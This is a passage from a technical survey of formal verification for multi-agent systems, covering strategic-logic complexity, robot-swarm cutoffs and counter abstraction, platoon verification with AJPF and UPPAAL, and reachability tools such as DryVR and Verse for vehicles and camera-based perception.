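No improvement could make the knowledge-based construction complete. If a program could turn every question about agents with recall into one about agents without recall while preserving the answer, it would decide an undecidable problem. Any reliable checker for agents with recall must therefore sometimes return "unknown" or run forever.

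For agents without recall, an algorithm can answer every question about a finite system. But P^NEXP contains EXP, and some problems in EXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. So no method, with or without a reduction, can decide every succinctly described instance in polynomial time, even if P equals NP. A fast two-way reduction that always produced a polynomial-size model would lower the complexity of ATL model checking from P^NEXP to Δ₂ᴾ, and complexity theorists believe these classes are far apart.

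These bounds concern the worst case. The systems in the proofs were built only to encode puzzles and Turing machines, so the proofs do not show how often models of trains, elections or robots are as hard to check. The train models are easy to reduce, although checking networks of this kind is PSPACE-hard in general. Experiments are needed to find out which realistic systems are easy.

When complexity is measured in the size of the model, ATL* is apparently harder than ATL, which may be why MCMAS supports only ATL under imperfect information. Under the new classification, the two are equally hard for succinct descriptions, so He and colleagues suggest investigating whether MCMAS could support ATL* efficiently.

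### A tool for agents that see everything

If every agent sees the whole global state, checking ATL* with perfect recall is decidable and 2EXP-complete. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first dedicated tool for this problem. The tool translates the goal into an automaton, combines it with the model and solves the resulting game between the coalition and the other agents, storing sets of states as BDDs.

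They compared it with an extension of MCMAS for a fragment of Strategy Logic that includes ATL*. Several processes share a resource, and the property is that each process can ensure it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | Seconds, ATL\*AS | Seconds, MCMAS extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 21 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 49 | 3.2 | 234 |
| 5 | 113 | 6.9 | 4,339 |
| 6 | 257 | 21 | 60,851 |

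With six processes, the time fell from almost 17 hours to 21 seconds. Both tools solve problems that are complete for the same class, and neither used a smaller model. The speedup came from better algorithms for building the automata and solving the games. However, the model is still tiny, with only 257 states.

The tool can check far larger models if every run ends after a limited number of steps. On a benchmark with counters, it checked more than three million states in under an hour and a half, while a version that lists states individually took over 27 hours to check nearly 500,000. Long formulas remain a problem. On a model of only about 1,000 states, the tool handled a goal with 18 nested parts, but with 19, all the programs that translate goals into automata ran out of resources.

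Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attacker and two defenders on a network of five servers. They calculated the smallest budget with which the defenders can keep a server from remaining compromised, which ranged from 10 to 14 depending on the defenders' rules for judging suspicious activity. Real defenders see only part of what the attacker does. The model approximates this by restricting which responses each level of suspicion allows, but the defenders' joint strategy may still depend on the global state. Defenders who see less might need a larger budget, so the calculated budgets are lower bounds for them.

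### Proofs that do not enumerate states

A deductive proof can avoid exploring states. In the train system, such a proof can show that either the light is green and the tunnel is empty, or the light is red and exactly one train is inside. This is true at the start. A train can enter only when the light is green, so it enters an empty tunnel and turns the light red. Leaving empties the tunnel and turns the light green, and returning changes neither. The claim therefore always holds, and these three short checks rule out a collision for any number of trains.

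An inductive invariant is a claim that holds initially and is preserved by every step. The hard part is finding one that is strong enough. For example, "there are never two trains in the tunnel" is true but not inductive by itself, because it allows a state where the light is green while one train is inside, and from there a second train could enter. The proof must also establish that the system never reaches that state.

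Finding invariants and writing proofs used to take experts a lot of work, and AI now does much of it. In *Hydrozoan* (2026), for example, AI wrote the Lean correctness proofs for two distributed protocols that let servers reach agreement even if some crash and others behave maliciously. The proofs take a few thousand lines per protocol and include a proof that the servers keep making progress. People need to read only the definitions and theorem statements, which are in separate files, because Lean checks the rest. A script rejects any file that leaves a step unproved or adds an assumption.

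*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) makes such proofs part of an automated search for new protocols. The property to be proved, which experts fix in advance, is that the replicated service behaves as if it carried out one operation at a time. An AI agent describes a candidate protocol in Lean, develops invariants and revises the proof in response to Lean's error messages. If the proof fails, the agent must work out whether the protocol is flawed, the description is wrong or the proof just needs more work. The agent sometimes copied incidental engineering choices into the description, which made the proof longer without making the description more faithful.

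Researchers are applying the same approach to program code. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) uses AI agents with Iris, a framework for proofs about concurrent programs. Iris lets a proof treat separate regions of memory independently, so the proof doesn't have to consider every order in which threads might act. In *TLA-Verus* (2026), language-model agents generate both the statements to be proved about a system's behaviour over time and the proofs.

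The two consensus projects prove properties of all runs rather than strategic abilities, but deduction can in principle prove those too. A strategy with 131,072 rows may have a one-line description, and a proof only has to show that every run following it achieves the goal. Undecidability rules out an algorithm for all cases but not a proof in a particular one. Proving that a coercer has *no* strategy is harder, since the argument must cover every possible strategy. When a search for a proof fails, the developer still does not know whether the property is false, whereas a model checker that finds a violation returns the run that produces it.

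## Robot swarms of any size

The invariant for the trains covers any number of trains, but somebody has to find it. Model checkers do not require the user to find an invariant, but each run covers only one fixed number of agents. This is a serious limitation for a robot swarm, a group of simple robots that all follow the same local rules. The designer often does not know how many robots a user will deploy, and some may break down.

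Parameterised verification checks whether a property holds for every number of agents. Checking a few sizes is not enough, because the result can change with each added robot. Suppose a lamp at the base is initially off, each robot presses a switch once to toggle it, and the robots leave together after the last press. The property "the lamp is off when the robots leave" holds if the number of robots is even and fails if it is odd.

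### No algorithm for every family

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can answer this question for all families of finite systems. One proof uses Turing machines, like the proof about agents with perfect recall. For a given machine and each number *n*, the system has *n* agents in a row, each of which stores one cell of the machine's tape. One agent also stores the machine's internal state and passes it to a neighbour when the head moves. The system simulates the machine until the computation needs more than *n* cells, and then stops.

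Each of these systems is finite, so a model checker can determine whether it reaches a halting state. If the machine runs forever, no system in the family reaches a halting state. If the machine halts, it uses only finitely many cells, so every large enough system reaches a halting state. An algorithm that could decide whether any system in the family reaches a halting state would therefore decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

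The agents in this construction have fixed neighbours, whereas swarm robots are usually interchangeable, but interchangeability alone does not make the problem decidable. Kouvaros (2015) notes in *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* that his general class of systems can simulate broadcast protocols, in which one agent signals to all the others at once. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide for all such protocols whether a given event eventually happens. Verifiers must therefore restrict the systems they consider or accept a method that sometimes gives no answer.

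### Counting robots instead of naming them

If 100 robots are each searching, carrying or resting, the full model has up to 3¹⁰⁰ global states, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Counter abstraction records how many robots are in each local state but not which ones. The reduced model therefore has at most 102 · 101 / 2 = 5,151 states, the number of ways to divide 100 robots among three local states.

The counts determine what can happen next only if swapping two robots leaves the initial states and the possible steps unchanged, as in symmetry reduction for the cryptographers. A leader with its own set of states would have to be kept separate from the counts. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) excludes such leaders.

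Counter abstraction loses information about individual robots. If a searching robot and a resting robot exchange states, the counts stay the same, so a checker cannot evaluate "robot 7 eventually rests". Tracking robot 7 individually and counting only the other 99 solves this. By symmetry, the result for robot 7 holds for every robot. Checking a property of all pairs requires tracking two robots individually.

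If the number of robots is unknown, the counts have no upper limit, so the reduced model is still infinite. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) therefore records only which local states contain at least one of the remaining robots. Three local states give seven possible non-empty sets, however large the swarm is. When a robot leaves a local state, the reduced model does not show whether it was the last one there, so the model includes both the case where the local state becomes empty and the case where it stays occupied.

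This model over-approximates every swarm with more robots than the formula mentions. If an "all runs" formula without X is true in the model, it is true in all those swarms. Kouvaros used this to verify that, in three processor cache protocols, a cache holding modified data knows that every other copy is invalid. The reduced models had 108 to 216 states and took at most six seconds to check, and the proofs cover any number of caches.

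The extra behaviours can also prevent a proof. Suppose each robot delivers one parcel and then stops. A swarm of *n* robots makes at most *n* deliveries, so deliveries always stop eventually. But in the reduced model, the local state *loaded* can stay occupied after every delivery, which allows a spurious run with endless deliveries.

### Cutoffs

If the reduced model gives no proof, a verifier can look for a cutoff, which is a number of agents *c* such that the formula has the same truth value for every swarm of *c* or more agents. The verifier then checks the sizes up to *c* with an ordinary model checker. The lamp property has no cutoff, because its truth value keeps changing as agents are added.

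In their 2013 article, Kouvaros and Lomuscio consider systems in which each step involves either one agent alone or all agents together. For these systems, the cutoff is simply the number of agents the formula names. Suppose the formula names two. The proof shows that a swarm of two and a swarm of *n* can match each other's runs:

- Given a run of *n* robots, replace every private step of the unnamed robots with an idle step. The result is a run of two robots with the same labels.
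- Given a run of two robots, let each additional robot copy robot 1. Whenever robot 1 takes a private step, the additional robots take the same step immediately afterwards. They are then ready for every joint step for which robot 1 is ready.

Copying adds steps but does not change the labels of the two named robots, so the runs are stuttering equivalent. Formulas with the "next" operator X could be used to count the added steps and thus the robots, and allowing such formulas can make the verification problem undecidable.

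The 2013 article applies this to robots that move along parallel tracks, each with a position sensor that may be off by one. A robot halts when its sensor reads at least 3, and it should stop between positions 2 and 4. The property to check is that a halted robot knows that every other robot is in this region. This property refers to two robots, so the cutoff is two. Checking the two-robot model, which has 201 states, took less than 0.1 seconds. Direct checks took 18 seconds for 30 robots and 868 seconds for 60, and a check for 90 did not finish within an hour.

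### Adding an environment

Most swarms also interact with their surroundings. In Kouvaros's framework, each type of agent, called a role, has a template that lists its local states and rules. Another template describes the environment, such as a signal controller or a shared base. A system of any size consists of copies of the agent templates and one environment, and it can take five kinds of step.

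| Kind of step | Participants |
|---|---|
| Asynchronous | one agent |
| Agent-environment | one agent and the environment |
| Role-synchronous | all agents of one role and the environment |
| Global-synchronous | all agents and the environment |
| Multi-role | two agents of different roles and the environment |

The copying argument can now fail. When train 1 enters the tunnel, the light turns red, so the other trains cannot copy it. Kouvaros therefore requires the environment to work like a lock. After interacting with one agent, it must return to its earlier state before interacting with another. The number of times other agents use it in between then cannot affect the named agents.

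The train controller meets this condition because the light is green before a train enters and again after it leaves. The property that two trains are never in the tunnel together involves two trains, so checking the earlier eight-state model proves it for any number of trains. The lamp violates the condition because each robot leaves it in a different state than before.

Kouvaros tested a version with ordinary and priority trains, for which the cutoff is two of each. The model at that cutoff has 64 states, and its reported checking time rounds to zero seconds. Checking larger systems directly took 1,317 seconds with 30 trains of each type and more than an hour with 40.

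### Two robots and three food sources

A foraging swarm shows how to calculate a cutoff when agents interact in pairs. Kouvaros's robots leave a nest, look for food and bring it back. Each robot is resting, walking, approaching food or scanning the area, and each food source is either undiscovered or found.

| Step | Robot | Food source |
|---|---|---|
| search | resting → walking | not involved |
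| fail | walking or scanning → resting | not involved |
| observe | walking or scanning → approaching | stays undiscovered |
| scan | approaching → scanning | stays undiscovered |
| reach | stays approaching | undiscovered → found |
| deposit | approaching → resting | stays found |

In every step that involves both, only one of them changes. The other only has to be in the right local state. The formula is that whenever a food source is found, every robot knows it, so it names one robot and one source. The cutoff must also include enough helpers to provide any partner these two might need:

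- The named source can become found only if some robot is approaching. One additional robot that stays in this state is enough.
- The named robot needs an undiscovered source for *observe* and *scan*, and a found one for *deposit*. Two additional sources are enough, one in each state.

This gives a cutoff of two robots and three sources. Once the helpers have moved into position, a system of this size can reproduce what the named robot and source do in any larger system. Every run of the smaller system is also possible in a larger one if the extra agents stay idle. The verifier has to check six systems, with one or two robots and one to three sources.

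Kouvaros reports that the formula is true, again in a time that rounds to zero. But it is false for the printed templates, even with one robot and one source. After depositing its food, the robot is back in its initial resting state, so it cannot know that the source has been found. Kouvaros also reports 648 states for the cutoff system, but the printed templates allow at most 4² · 2³ = 128, so the robots he tested must have stored more information than the printed ones.

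### When the method gives an answer

The cutoff depends on which kinds of step the system uses.

| Steps allowed | Cutoff | When there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| alone, by role, all together | number of agents named | never |
| alone, with the environment, all together | number of agents named | the environment does not work like a lock |
| alone, with the environment, in pairs | number named, plus helpers | the environment does not work like a lock |
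| all five kinds | found by search | the search may never end |

Each role needs at least one agent even if the formula names none. In the third row, one partner in each pair must keep its local state, as in the foraging example.

All four rows cover "all runs" formulas without X, including "knows" but not "does not know", so they exclude the anonymity of the cryptographers.

The search in the last row compares the reduced model with swarms of increasing size. It stops when a swarm can match everything the named robots do in the reduced model. It also checks that additional robots can always get ready for global-synchronous steps, because these steps require every robot and one additional robot in the wrong local state could block them.

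### A robot that never rejoins the swarm

The alpha algorithm is meant to keep a swarm together using short-range radio. A robot counts as connected if enough others are within range. A connected robot moves straight ahead. If it loses its connection, it turns round and keeps going until it is connected again, then makes a random 90-degree turn. Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked whether every robot knows it will be connected again and again.

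Earlier researchers had found that the property fails for three robots, but a larger swarm might still have satisfied it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio placed the robots on a five-by-five grid whose opposite edges are joined and gave them a radio range of one cell. The reduced model did not satisfy the property, so their program searched for a cutoff. It found a cutoff of three after about nine minutes, then took another 15 seconds to check the three-robot swarm, which has 177,243 states. The property fails for that swarm and therefore for every larger one. A direct check of five robots took 197 seconds, and a direct check of seven timed out.

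In the counterexample, two robots first go east and one goes west. The lone robot is then two cells behind the others and out of range. It turns round and follows them at the same speed, so the distance never changes. The same run works for larger swarms if all robots but one go east, which confirms the result by hand.

The article requires two neighbours for a connection, but the pair going east counts as connected in this run, so one neighbour must have been enough. The definitions also let the whole swarm stand still forever, so two robots that separate might never reconnect. Yet the article reports that the property holds for two robots, so the program apparently excluded such runs.

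Cutoffs can be larger when all robots move at once. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio analyse the Beta algorithm, in which robots also exchange information about their neighbours. In his thesis, Kouvaros calculates a cutoff of 16 for the property that every robot knows the swarm will eventually become permanently connected, and he concludes that the property is false.

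### Swarms that act at random

Many swarm algorithms involve chance, for instance from random walks or noisy sensors. Lomuscio and Pirovano add probabilities to the templates in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*. The order in which agents act is still not random, so a *scheduler* chooses the next action. The program verifies claims of the form "the probability of γ is at most *p* under every scheduler".

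As before, the reduced model records which local states are occupied. Each scheduler for a concrete swarm has a counterpart in the reduced model that gives γ the same probability. The highest probability of γ in the reduced model is therefore an upper bound for all larger swarms. Applying the method to "not γ" gives a lower bound on the probability of γ. If the highest probability in the reduced model exceeds *p*, the program returns "FAIL", because the probability in concrete swarms might not exceed *p*.

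The proof has a gap for swarms with several types of robot. It covers swarms with more robots of *every* type than the formula names, and the program separately checks the smallest sizes. For example, if the formula names only one robot, which has no sensors, neither step covers a swarm made up of that robot and five robots with sensors. A verifier could close the gap by also checking reduced models that have no unnamed robots of certain types.

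In the first experiment, robots with noisy sensors try to stop in a target region and then signal robots without sensors to stop. The probability that a robot without a sensor stops outside the region rises with the number of robots that have one. Two units before the target's centre, just outside the region, a sensor triggers a stop with probability 0.2. With one reading per position, the probability that at least one of *n* robots stops there is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one robot and 79% for seven. The upper bound for all sizes is 1, which gives no information about any particular swarm, but no smaller upper bound would be correct for all of them.

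The second experiment modelled foraging by two types of robot with different search ranges. The reduced model had 766,977 states and took 255 seconds to build. For any number of robots, the probability of bringing home food is at most 25% in fewer than 4 steps and at most 90% in fewer than 10. These are upper bounds under the most favourable scheduler, so they do not guarantee that the swarm finds food. They also do not apply to clock time, because each step is a single action by one robot, and a thousand robots could take a thousand steps in the time one robot takes one.

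In the third experiment, transmitters send messages over four channels while jammers try to disrupt them. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.8 on a free channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. The table shows upper bounds on the probability that some messages do not arrive in time, for any number of transmitters and jammers.

| Messages | 25 rounds | 35 rounds | 45 rounds |
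|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 99.4% | 86.5% | 50.9% |

The largest reduced model had about 1.1 million states and took less than five minutes to build and check. The results can be confirmed by hand. In the worst case, every channel is jammed and only one transmitter tries in each round, and the probability of fewer than six successes in 25 attempts, each with a 0.3 chance of success, is also 19.4%.

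### Differing robots, failures and positions

Real swarms may contain different kinds of robot, which roles can represent if the number of kinds is fixed and each kind has a template. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extend parameterised verification to agents that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Robots may also store quantities that have no fixed upper limit. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017), in *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction*, handle these by replacing the exact values with a finite set of conditions on them, and apply the method to a version of the trains example.

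The model of the alpha algorithm includes robots that become inactive, but not broken robots that keep moving or send false signals. Lomuscio and Pirovano mention later versions of Kouvaros's tool that can handle faulty agents, and other methods for systems that agents may join or leave while the system is running.

A swarm may also face opponents. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) considers an unknown number of robots attacking a position defended by a robot cannon. It uses logical formulas to check whether any number of attackers can reach a given kind of state. Checking what agents can enforce is harder. *Parameterised model checking for alternating-time temporal logic* (2016) shows that this problem is undecidable in general, but gives a complete method for one class of systems.

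Positions are a greater obstacle because each robot's position is part of its local state. In the alpha model, 25 cells, four directions, two modes of movement and two connection values give 400 local states, even without the phases of each round. Counting the robots in each local state helps when many robots share a few states, but much less when there are more states than robots. With five robots, it reduces about 10¹³ combinations to 87 billion, a factor of less than 120. If the checker records only which local states are occupied, there can be up to 2⁴⁰⁰ − 1 different sets of occupied states.

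A finite grid also limits which properties a verifier can study. The alpha model lets any number of robots share a cell, which real robots cannot do. If each cell could hold only one robot, the grid would hold at most 25 robots, so there would be no larger swarms to verify. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that their method cannot handle collision avoidance, because it assumes a finite environment.

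## Cars and drones in continuous space

The robots in the alpha algorithm moved between 25 cells, but a car's position, speed and heading can take any value within a range, so even one car on an empty road has infinitely many states. UPPAAL could group the clock values in the Estonian election model into finitely many symbolic states because all clocks run at the same rate, but in general no such grouping exists for vehicle motion.

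Engineers often model vehicles as hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has finitely many modes, such as cruising and braking. Each mode has equations that determine how position, speed and other continuous variables change. Other conditions determine when the system can or must switch modes and what values the variables take after the switch.

Verifiers reduce these models in two main ways. They either separate the decision-making software from the physics and check only the software, or keep the physics and compute with whole sets of states at once.

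### Checking what a program decides

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues take the first approach in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). In their systems, a control system steers and brakes, while a program called a rational agent makes the higher-level decisions. The program stores its beliefs, goals and intentions explicitly. A belief is an entry in the program's memory and, unlike knowledge in the sense of K, can be false.

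The physical world affects the program only through the beliefs that sensors and messages put into it. The method therefore replaces the world with arbitrary incoming beliefs:

1. Work out from the program which beliefs can arrive from outside.
2. Let a model checker run the program with every possible combination of them and check the property.
3. If necessary, add explicit assumptions about the environment and derive further properties.
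4. Combine the results for individual agents by deduction.

Arbitrary inputs over-approximate the world, because the combinations tried include whatever the sensors report. An "all runs" property of the program verified with arbitrary inputs therefore holds in any environment. However, there are many combinations, and some could never occur, such as a car being 5 metres behind another and a moment later 500 metres behind it. If such a combination causes a violation, the verifier can exclude it with an assumption, which is then stated in the result.

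The properties also change. The verifier checks G B ¬*bad*, where B means "the agent believes", instead of G ¬*bad*, "nothing bad ever happens". Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the new property as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula is stronger. A car with no information about the next lane satisfies the paraphrase, but it satisfies the formula only if it believes that nothing bad is happening.

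They say the method's guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". If a faulty sensor reports that a lane is clear and the car pulls out and hits another, the program's decision still counts as correct. They consider such decisions the right thing to verify in a program that replaces a human operator, who also has to act on the information available. A separate analysis of the control system has to cover the physical effects of the program's actions.

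### A platoon in two halves

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the method to platoons, in which vehicles automatically follow a leader driven by a professional. A vehicle that wants to join in front of vehicle X goes through these steps:

1. It asks the leader for permission.
2. The leader tells X to widen its gap to about 17 metres and, once X has done so, agrees to the request.
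3. The newcomer's driver changes lane by hand.
4. The newcomer switches on automatic speed control, closes up and, within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, switches on automatic steering.
5. It reports to the leader, who tells X to return to the normal gap of about 5 metres.

The researchers wanted to verify the program that controls the vehicles rather than a model of it. The checker AJPF can do this because it runs the program and explores all its executions, but it cannot handle time limits and is too slow for several vehicles at once. The researchers therefore divided the properties between AJPF and UPPAAL.

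| Property | Checker |
|---|---|
| A vehicle that never believes the leader has agreed never starts to change lane | AJPF |
| A vehicle that never believes it has changed lane never switches on automatic speed control | AJPF |
| A vehicle that asks to join and receives agreement eventually starts to change lane | AJPF |
| When a vehicle receives agreement, the vehicle making room has already done so | UPPAAL |
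| Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds | UPPAAL |
| Leaving takes between 30 and 50 seconds | UPPAAL |

The first property is enough to ensure that a vehicle never changes lane *before* the leader agrees, even though it looks weaker than that requirement. This is because AJPF tries every pattern of messages. If the program could change lane too early in some run, it could also do so in a run that starts identically but where the agreement never arrives.

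A theorem joins the two halves. It has two premises:

- Each agent program satisfies its belief properties when it receives arbitrary inputs without time limits.
- The whole timed system satisfies the timing properties when a simple automaton, which describes only inputs and outputs, replaces each program.

The complete system then satisfies both kinds of property. The first premise carries over to the complete system because removing time limits only adds behaviours. For example, "a message arrives within 3 seconds" becomes "a message eventually arrives". The theorem requires every property to concern either one agent's beliefs or time, but not both, so it doesn't cover "within five seconds, the vehicle believes that it has joined".

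The proof also assumes that the simple automata have the same timed behaviour as the programs they replace. Kamali and colleagues built these automata by hand, derived formulas that describe their behaviour, and used AJPF to check that the program satisfies the formulas. This confirms the match only for the behaviour that the formulas describe. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in unproved connections of this kind.

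AJPF took around 12 hours to check a single vehicle's program, while UPPAAL took less than 3 seconds for a leader and three followers. AJPF could not verify any property once the program included procedures for maintaining or dissolving the platoon when messages are delayed, so the program omits them.

The timing results depend on the durations in the model. According to the article, a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds, while changing a gap and closing up take 5 to 15 seconds each. Joining requires one lane change, closing up once and changing a gap twice, which would take 30 to 70 seconds, but the verified bounds are 50 to 90 seconds. The bounds for joining and leaving both fit if changing a gap takes 15 to 25 seconds, so the model probably used that range.

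Neither half shows that the vehicles keep their distance on the road. The researchers leave the speed and steering controllers to control engineering.

### Enclosing every possible movement

To prove that vehicles never collide, a verifier has to model their motion. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can then be in, from any permitted starting state. Tools usually cannot compute this set exactly, so they enclose it in a larger set with a simple shape, such as a box that gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. The sets for successive times form a tube.

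The tube over-approximates the reachable states, so if it contains no collision state, no collision can occur within the period analysed. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that state.

Suppose one car always drives exactly 5 metres behind another, and the front car is between 20 and 22 metres along the road. The rear car is then between 15 and 17 metres. A box stores only these two ranges, so it also contains a state with the front car at 20 and the rear car at 17, only 3 metres apart. If the front car could be anywhere between 20 and 26 metres, the box would also contain states in which the rear car has passed through the front one. A tool would then report a possible collision, although the cars always stay 5 metres apart. The box loses the connection between the two positions, just as removing *vt* lost the connection between a voter's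 two receipts.

As with merged states, the remedy is to split. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015) describes a common procedure:

1. Cover the starting states with small balls.
2. Simulate one run from the centre of each ball.
3. Widen this run into a tube that contains every run starting in the ball.
4. If the tube touches an unsafe state, replace the ball with smaller ones and repeat.

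The third step needs a bound on how quickly neighbouring runs can move apart. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) gives a general bound, under which the distance between two runs grows at most by a factor of e^(*Lt*) in time *t*. The constant *L* limits how much the rates of change differ between nearby states. With *L* = 1 per second, two runs that start 10 centimetres apart could be almost 15 metres apart after five seconds. This bound is too coarse for traffic, so tools search for tighter ones.

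Often there is only a simulator, with no equations from which to derive a bound. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) estimates the bound from sample runs. If distances between runs grow by at most a factor of *K*e^(γ*t*), the logarithm of the growth factor, plotted against time, stays on or below a straight line. The tool therefore looks for a line that lies above all the sampled points. In the paper's experiments, 15 to 20 simulations typically gave a bound that held for nearly 100% of simulations.

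Fan and colleagues prove that the tube contains every run, provided the learned bound is correct. Learning theory shows only that the bound is very likely correct, so from this point the guarantee is statistical. A run that breaks the bound could leave the tube and end in a collision.

### Agents, maps and sensors

Li, Braught and colleagues (2026), in *Verse*, present a tool that computes tubes for several vehicles at once. The user describes a scenario in Python, using three kinds of component:

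- An *agent* has a few modes, a program that chooses between them, and equations or a simulator for its motion.
- A *map* contains the tracks that agents can follow and determines which mode changes each track allows, so a car cannot move into a lane that doesn't exist.
- A *sensor* determines what an agent observes of the others. It can return a range of values to represent noise.

In one example, a car changes lane when another car in the same lane is between 6 and 8 metres ahead. If the sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the car may change lane at any true distance between 5.5 and 8.5 metres, so Verse has to follow all these possibilities.

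Verse builds a tree by computing boxes for all agents over a short time step, determining which mode changes could occur somewhere in those boxes, and starting a branch for each. It therefore generates only the combinations of modes that it reaches. For seven cars on five parallel lanes, it explored 37 discrete states in 90 seconds on a laptop.

Li and colleagues compared Verse with JuliaReach. JuliaReach needs a single automaton that lists all combinations of modes in advance, but it uses shapes that preserve connections between variables. In the main test, vehicles drive in a line and the first brakes. Each of the others brakes once a vehicle ahead is within 18 metres. Both tools proved that no vehicle comes within 1 metre of the one ahead.

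| Vehicles | Mode combinations, Verse | Mode combinations, JuliaReach | Seconds, Verse | Seconds, JuliaReach | Guaranteed gap, Verse | Guaranteed gap, JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 1.8 | 77.5 | 11.13 m | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 7 | 27 | 6.2 | 242.6 | 7.70 m | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 11 | 81 | 21.5 | 446.8 | 4.26 m | 11.97 m |

Verse was 21 to 42 times faster than JuliaReach. In a second test, with two cars changing lanes, it was 43 times faster and visited 5 combinations of modes, while the automaton for JuliaReach contained 11,025.

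The gap that Verse can guarantee falls by about 3.4 metres with each added vehicle. Each vehicle's braking time depends on the vehicle ahead, and the boxes turn this dependence into extra uncertainty, which accumulates along the line. If the guaranteed gap kept falling at this rate, it would be only about 0.8 metres for five vehicles, and Verse could no longer prove the property, even if the true gap stayed the same. Li and colleagues give the true gap as 11.5 to 12.9 metres. A guaranteed gap cannot exceed the true one, so either the 11.5-metre figure doesn't apply to these runs or JuliaReach's guarantee is slightly too high.

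Most of the published Verse examples use DryVR to compute the tubes, so their results are only as reliable as the bounds DryVR learns from simulations. JuliaReach computes its sets from equations, without samples. Verse can also use other programs for this step, but a coarser tube can create extra branches. With NeuReach, which trains a neural network for each mode, a three-car scenario grew from 7 discrete states to 49, and the running time rose from 41 seconds to 33 minutes.

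How the user describes a system also affects precision. For a controller that acts 100 times a second, Verse's final set was 1.2 times as large as the initial set when the motion simulator handled the controller's actions. When each action was a separate mode change, the final set was 105 times as large as the initial set, because Verse drew a new box at every change.

### Two cars and one empty lane

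In Verse's underlying model, agents change mode one at a time, in every possible order. Li and colleagues write that the analysis therefore remains sound even when the order matters, but by their definitions it can miss a collision.

Suppose two cars drive on either side of an empty middle lane, and each moves into it unless it observes that the other is already doing so. Real cars can decide at the same moment and collide. In the model, one car always goes first, and the other observes this before any time has passed and stays in its lane, so the collision never occurs, whichever car goes first.

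The article's condition for when the order doesn't matter covers only changes to continuous variables such as position and speed. But in its highway example, a car can also observe the other car's mode. A user can avoid the problem by letting cars observe only continuous variables that do not jump when a car changes mode.

Verse also cannot model vehicles whose motion depends continuously on one another, because its agents can influence each other only through mode changes. This rules out a platoon controller that constantly adjusts a vehicle's speed to the position of the vehicle ahead. Verse therefore cannot be used for the part of the analysis that Kamali and colleagues left to control engineering.

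### Cameras and neural networks

Verse's sensors have simple error ranges, whereas the errors of a neural network that interprets camera images depend on light, weather and the vehicle's position. Nobody can write a formula for every image a camera might produce, so *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) replaces the camera and the network with a simple model, called an approximate abstraction. For each true position, the model gives a set of estimates that the network might return.

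In the main example, a network estimates how far a vehicle is from the centre of its lane and at what angle it is driving, and a controller steers accordingly. Hsieh constructs the abstraction in three steps:

1. Divide the vehicle's positions and headings into cells.
2. In each cell, fit a linear function that predicts the network's average estimate from the true values.
3. Find the largest circle around this prediction in which every estimate leads to a safe next step.

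The abstraction is safe by construction, but it may not contain everything the network does. This differs from an ordinary over-approximation, which always contains the real behaviour and which the verifier has to prove safe. Hsieh estimates how often the abstraction contains the network's output by testing at least 300 simulated images per cell and counting how many of the network's estimates lie in the circle.

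If 285 of 300 estimates (95%) lie in the circle, the true proportion is at least 88.8% with 90% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives this margin of 6.2 percentage points. But the confidence applies to each cell separately. The finest division has 160 cells, so the expected number of wrong lower bounds could be as high as 16. To be 90% confident in all 160 bounds together, Hsieh would need a margin of about 11 points.

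The 88.8% figure refers to single images, sampled evenly from simulated positions, roads and lighting conditions. Real driving may produce a very different mix of images. The figure is not the probability that the vehicle stays in its lane, and Hsieh warns against treating it as a probability of safety for the whole system.

The proportion exceeded 90% in some cells but was very low near the centre of the lane, because the safety condition required that the vehicle's deviation never increase. When the deviation is almost zero, hardly any estimate is accurate enough to meet this condition, although the vehicle is in no danger. Requiring only that the vehicle stay within a safe region avoided this problem, but the proportion was then low near the region's edge.

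Hsieh also studied drones that keep formation by comparing images from their downward-facing cameras. The thesis uses the largest errors observed in 10,000 simulated positions as upper limits on the error at different distances between drones. The errors rose sharply beyond about 14 metres, where the two images share too few features. A mathematical proof uses such limits to derive how far the drones can stray from their formation. The derivation is exact, but errors larger than those in the sample may be possible.

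In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) obtain a probability for whole runs. Conformal prediction bounds a new error by ranking it against recorded ones. Suppose a researcher records the perception error in 99 runs and then makes another run under the same conditions. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 95% probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error.

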